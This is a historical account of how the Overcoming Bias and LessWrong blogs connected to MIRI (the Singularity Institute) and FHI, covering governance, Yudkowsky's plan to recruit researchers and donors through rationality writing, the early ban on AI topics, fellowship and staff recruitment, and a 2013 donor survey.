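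The same user found that Lightcone's bylaws made Habryka its sole member, with the power to remove the other two directors. Habryka had believed they could dismiss him, and when he learned otherwise he said he would look into it and correct it. Until he does, MIRI's hold on the domain and the licence is the main outside check on how he runs the site. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, advises only occasionally.

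### The end of the tie with FHI

FHI kept no comparable rights in LessWrong, and it is unclear whether it ever had any. A reader who commented on the January 2009 plan wanted the new site to use the address community.overcomingbias.com, a subdomain of Hanson's blog. LessWrong had its own domain instead, so it could drop its association with FHI by editing a sentence on its About page.

Hanson's FHI appointment outlasted the credit line. He was still a research associate there when MIRI published the AI-Foom debate in 2013, and remained one until Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. By then Overcoming Bias had been mainly his personal blog for 15 years.

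## Recruiting staff, fellows and donors through the two sites

While he was writing for Overcoming Bias and preparing LessWrong, Yudkowsky told readers he hoped that some of them, having come to read about reasoning, would go on to work on AI safety or help pay for it. His recruiting worked best with donors. The number of staff who joined the institutes because of the two sites is harder to estimate, because some people who moved from the blog to an institute probably already knew someone there.

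### The recruiting aim

As early as 2003, Yudkowsky had wanted to use a book on rationality to attract programmers. His post *And Say No More Of It* (9 February 2009) gives the fullest statement of what he wanted from the blogs. In it he admitted to many ulterior motives for taking part in the two sites. One of the simpler ones was to first "produce rationalists" and then "try to recruit some of them" to the cause of Friendly AI, his name for AI whose goals would be safe for humanity. He had spent years trying to build a movement directly around such ideas, and it "just wasn't getting traction".

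He explained the plan by working backwards from the goal. Nobody should switch on a self-improving AI until someone had worked out the theory of making it friendly. That work would require mathematically able people who had fully absorbed the idea that minds are part of nature, and they would need a regular income. None of this could happen until the project had far more supporters than it had in 2009, so the plan covered donors as well as researchers.

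Yudkowsky thought rationality was easier to promote than AI safety because many people already respected it. It also gave supporters something to do, since anybody could hold an event or hand out flyers about clear thinking, while outsiders could do little to help with research on AI theory. He illustrated the value of volunteering with an old example of a lawyer who spends an hour working in a soup kitchen. The lawyer would do more good by working that hour at his job and donating the pay, but someone who has volunteered is more likely to give real money later.

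Yudkowsky also put limits on the recruiting. He argued that a writer who talked too much about the cause would fail to write well about rationality, and that the community had to matter for its own sake. In *Rationality*, an essay for LessWrong, he wrote that after "years of bogging down" he had turned to creating rationalists. Not all of them would care about his own project, "and that's fine", since other causes would benefit from them too. The essay also quotes the incoming president of an unnamed organisation, almost certainly Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute. The president said that the organisation had had little luck telling people that its work was the best thing they could do, while the X-Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, had done very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do.

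*History of Less Wrong*, a wiki account by Deku-shrub, is similar but secondhand. According to it, Yudkowsky tried and failed to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to people on an earlier mailing list. He then worked directly on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and switched to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. By this account, he meant to return to research once the community could sustain itself, while continuing to find and train new researchers. In his own post, Yudkowsky wrote about recruiting but not about a training programme.

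### Two months without AI

In the same February post, Yudkowsky announced that, at his own request, LessWrong would ban discussion of Friendly AI and the singularity (the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and begin to improve themselves) for its first two months. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, the ban ran until the end of April 2009, which fits the site's opening in late February. Users joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and sometimes about "The Institute that Must Not be Named", meaning the Singularity Institute.

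The ban was partly for balance, because Yudkowsky had just spent months writing about AI, including in his debate with Hanson. He apologised to readers who had no interest in the subject. He also worried that a site for a general audience would narrow its focus until it disappeared.

His main reason was psychological. He thought AI was one of those subjects, like quantum mechanics, that "tend to drive people crazy, even if there's truth behind them". It also seemed to drain enthusiasm from the work leading up to it. He wrote that the prospect of building the AI made handing out flyers seem dull, even though someone who believes the flyers help both rationality and Friendly AI should in theory be keener than someone who believes they help rationality alone. The ban fit his recruiting plan because he was trying to protect the community he hoped to recruit from.

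Some readers had instead come for the AI posts. One, who had been reading for only two months, begged Yudkowsky to bring them back. Another thought the recruiting was nearly finished, since the cause needed only one billionaire and he had probably already reached someone who would become one.

The ban was too short to keep readers away from the institute for long. A later commenter on the same post wanted LessWrong to separate from the institute. Another suggested inviting other causes to recruit on LessWrong, and wondered why none had come when Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they would be welcome. The institute seems to have had little competition for LessWrong's readers then.

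### Appeals to readers

Yudkowsky had made a direct appeal two weeks before he announced the ban. His post of 27 January 2009 about the future of Overcoming Bias ended with news of the Singularity Institute, which he called "my host organization". Tyler Emerson was leaving as executive director, and Vassar was becoming president. Vassar usually worked on the East Coast but would be in the San Francisco Bay Area for the next couple of days. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone there who was seriously interested in getting involved talk to Vassar or him, and gave Vassar's email address.

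The blog gave the institute an easy way to reach possible recruits. A small nonprofit would normally have had trouble announcing its new president's travel plans to such a large audience. It is unknown how many people accepted the invitation or whether any of them later worked for the institute.

In December 2009, after the ban had ended, the institute made a more formal appeal on LessWrong for Visiting Fellows to work with it for a limited time. By September 2011 its website listed 27 of them, according to *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. They had studied at universities including Harvard, Stanford, Yale, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Auckland and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

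Readers disagreed about what the number of fellows showed. One thought the programme was something the institute did much better than FHI. Another objected that visitors were an input to the institute's work, not a result of it, and that the list would look just as good if all 27 had "twiddled their thumbs all day". The number is also weak evidence about recruiting, since nobody has sorted the fellows by how they first heard of the institute. Some may have come through friends, university groups or the Singularity Summit.

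FHI, by contrast, reported many requests to visit from students and scholars but accepted only a few because it lacked room. Oxford's name meant that it had little need to look for visitors on a blog. Its guests included the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and the philosopher David Chalmers. Muehlhauser cited Chalmers as an example of the academics the Summit had attracted.

### From the blog to the institutes

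Shulman was one of the blog's first listed contributors in 2006 and wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. By 2011 he had written papers for the Singularity Institute. The blog came before those papers, but it probably didn't introduce him to its organisers. The first contributors were mostly the organisers' acquaintances, so he very likely knew Hanson or Yudkowsky before he was listed. The blog may still have helped by giving him somewhere to show what he could do.

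Stuart Armstrong is the most likely example of someone FHI recruited through the blog. He wasn't on the early list, but he had made at least ten contributions by December 2007, when he was not on FHI's staff. By September 2011 he was one of its three regular researchers, alongside Bostrom and Sandberg. FHI's director also wrote for the blog and could have read Armstrong's posts for years before hiring him. But Armstrong could have met FHI's staff some other way. Confirming the link would take a statement from him crediting the blog or an explanation of the hire from FHI.

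FHI usually hired through the academic job market. It chose Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher of mind, from more than 170 applicants. He left for a regular philosophy job, and Althaus complained that Mandelbaum's papers had little to do with existential risk. One was about the philosopher John Locke's answer to a puzzle about sight and touch. Shulman thought FHI's past hires included "some hits and some misses" by that standard, and estimated that a two-year postdoc cost about $200,000.

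*SIAI vs. FHI achievements* quotes a comment in which Bostrom said that FHI could headhunt somebody who was already contributing to its field or try to bring in someone new who would otherwise have worked on something else. A blog makes headhunting easier because an employer can see what people write when nobody is paying them. Even a few such hires would have mattered to FHI, which had only two researchers for half of the period from 2008 to 2010.

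Muehlhauser, who was on the Singularity Institute's staff by September 2011, gave the most enthusiastic account of how well the sites recruited people. In that month's discussion he called the Sequences "the best tool I know for creating rational transhumanists". He was explaining how others came to the cause and did not describe his own path. He also had an obvious reason to speak well of his employer's methods.

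In 2012, Hanson wanted more time for a book, so Shulman, Katja Grace and Robert Wiblin joined him as co-bloggers on Overcoming Bias. The arrangement ended in 2013, when Hanson decided that his working habits had changed. Shulman had already worked with the Singularity Institute when he joined, so in his case the blog drew on the institute's circle rather than the reverse. Grace and Wiblin's time as co-bloggers is evidence that they belonged to the same social world as Hanson, but not that either institute found them through the blog.

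Some LessWrong users had also known Yudkowsky for years through SL4, his mailing list on transhumanism and superintelligent AI. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", a rating for ideas about the future that most people would find extremely disturbing. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000, five months before the Singularity Institute incorporated, though Deku-shrub puts the list's creation at around 2001. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky from SL4 to LessWrong and then gave money or time to the institute would look like a LessWrong recruit, even though they had joined SL4 first.

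Some readers also became interested in the singularity through rationality, as Yudkowsky had planned. One LessWrong user told a newcomer that the site was for rationality, not AI proposals, but added that "a few of us" had come to the singularity that way. "A few" suggests that this was not the usual route.

### How Jaan Tallinn found the institute

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, became one of the institute's most important donors. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, an interview with Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference, he said the argument that persuaded him most was recursive self-improvement, the process at issue in the AI-Foom debate. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the idea in 1965, but Tallinn read about it "from Overcoming Bias when Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing there".

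Tallinn may not have first encountered Yudkowsky's work through the blog. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" first hooked him. Yudkowsky wrote the first version in 1996, ten years before Overcoming Bias opened. Tallinn then discovered that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts. He wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone, and spent most of a year reading them.

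The two accounts fit together if the old essay caught Tallinn's attention and the blog posts convinced him. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) supports this. In that May 2011 call, Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which it had been the first group to bring to his attention. He also considered the Singularity Summit a valuable place to discuss these ideas. Yudkowsky's writing therefore won over a major donor who had not seen much of the institute's technical work.

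Tallinn also supported work outside the institute. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects, usually starting with a small amount and giving more to those that grew. He had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Yudkowsky had told LessWrong's readers to expect something like this, since "you can't capture all the value you create".

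### The 2013 donor survey

The best figures come from MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came into contact with the institute, and about 35 people replied.

| First contact with MIRI | Donors |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong | 21 |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 4 |
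| Other sources | About 10 |

About 60% of the larger donors who replied had found the Singularity Institute through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Another four had found it through his Harry Potter story, in which the hero applies scientific reasoning to magic, and including them raises the share to about 70%. Yudkowsky began publishing the story online in February 2010. Muehlhauser did not count Overcoming Bias and LessWrong separately, and after 2009 many readers would have found the old Overcoming Bias posts on LessWrong.

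The survey counted donors but not how much they gave. Between March 2013 and February 2014, three people provided more than half of MIRI's fundraising income: Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in cryptocurrency, Peter Thiel $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. Thiel had joined the institute's advisers nine months before Overcoming Bias opened, so the blog can't have introduced him. There is no record of how McCaleb found MIRI. Other individual gifts and matching money from employers came to $690,000, and this is probably where readers of the two sites mattered most.

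The timing of the survey also affects the result. By 2013, people who had supported the institute for its work on rationality were moving their donations to the Center for Applied Rationality, as both organisations had planned. Those who still gave to MIRI cared about AI, and nearly all respondents said its mission was part of their reason for giving. A survey in 2010 might have found more donors from the two sites, but fewer who wanted to pay for AI research.

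In comments under *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge*, one LessWrong reader reported giving $5,000. Another gave $10,000 after carrying out a plan to get a job in Silicon Valley and donate the earnings to MIRI, and a third asked whether it was insane to try this somewhere so expensive.

The Summit and other projects also brought in supporters. Shulman described an audience of nearly a thousand at a Summit in New York, including many investors, entrepreneurs, scientists and talented students. Muehlhauser also mentioned work behind the scenes with Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, two groups that encourage people to do more good with their money and careers. MIRI thought some supporters had bought Summit tickets instead of donating. These other influences make it hard to test Yudkowsky's claim, in a 2011 interview, that the institute had been growing faster since he began explaining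 the basics. Its revenue rose by almost half from 2008 to 2009, but no one has separated the blogs' contribution from the Summit's.

MIRI concluded in 2013 that it had great trouble finding new donors among people who did not already know about rationality, effective altruism or AI risk. It decided to send new contacts to those communities first and usually to wait before asking them for money. This made Yudkowsky's 2009 idea part of the institute's fundraising strategy.

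### Donations to FHI

No similar survey of FHI's donors has been found, but the available figures suggest that blog readers gave it very little at first. Its donations for October 2008 to September 2009, the year LessWrong opened, came almost entirely from four sources. An unnamed philanthropist gave £161,308, the Bright Horizons Foundation gave £46,072, and two more unnamed philanthropists gave £13,435 and £9,392. Everybody else together gave £780, so Overcoming Bias had clearly not brought FHI many small donors, though one of the unnamed philanthropists may have read it.

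Geography may have been part of the reason. An American LessWrong user who considered giving to FHI found that only people in Britain seemed able to donate directly. Americans apparently had to donate to a separate organisation and include a written request to pass the money on. The user called this a trivial inconvenience and left their existing donation plans unchanged, but later withdrew the comment.

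The sites brought FHI some goodwill. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), a donor who had discovered these issues through Yudkowsky's writing said they trusted MIRI and FHI because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had shown their abilities "across many blog posts, discussions, and papers". The donor acknowledged that learning about the subject from Yudkowsky could bias this judgement.
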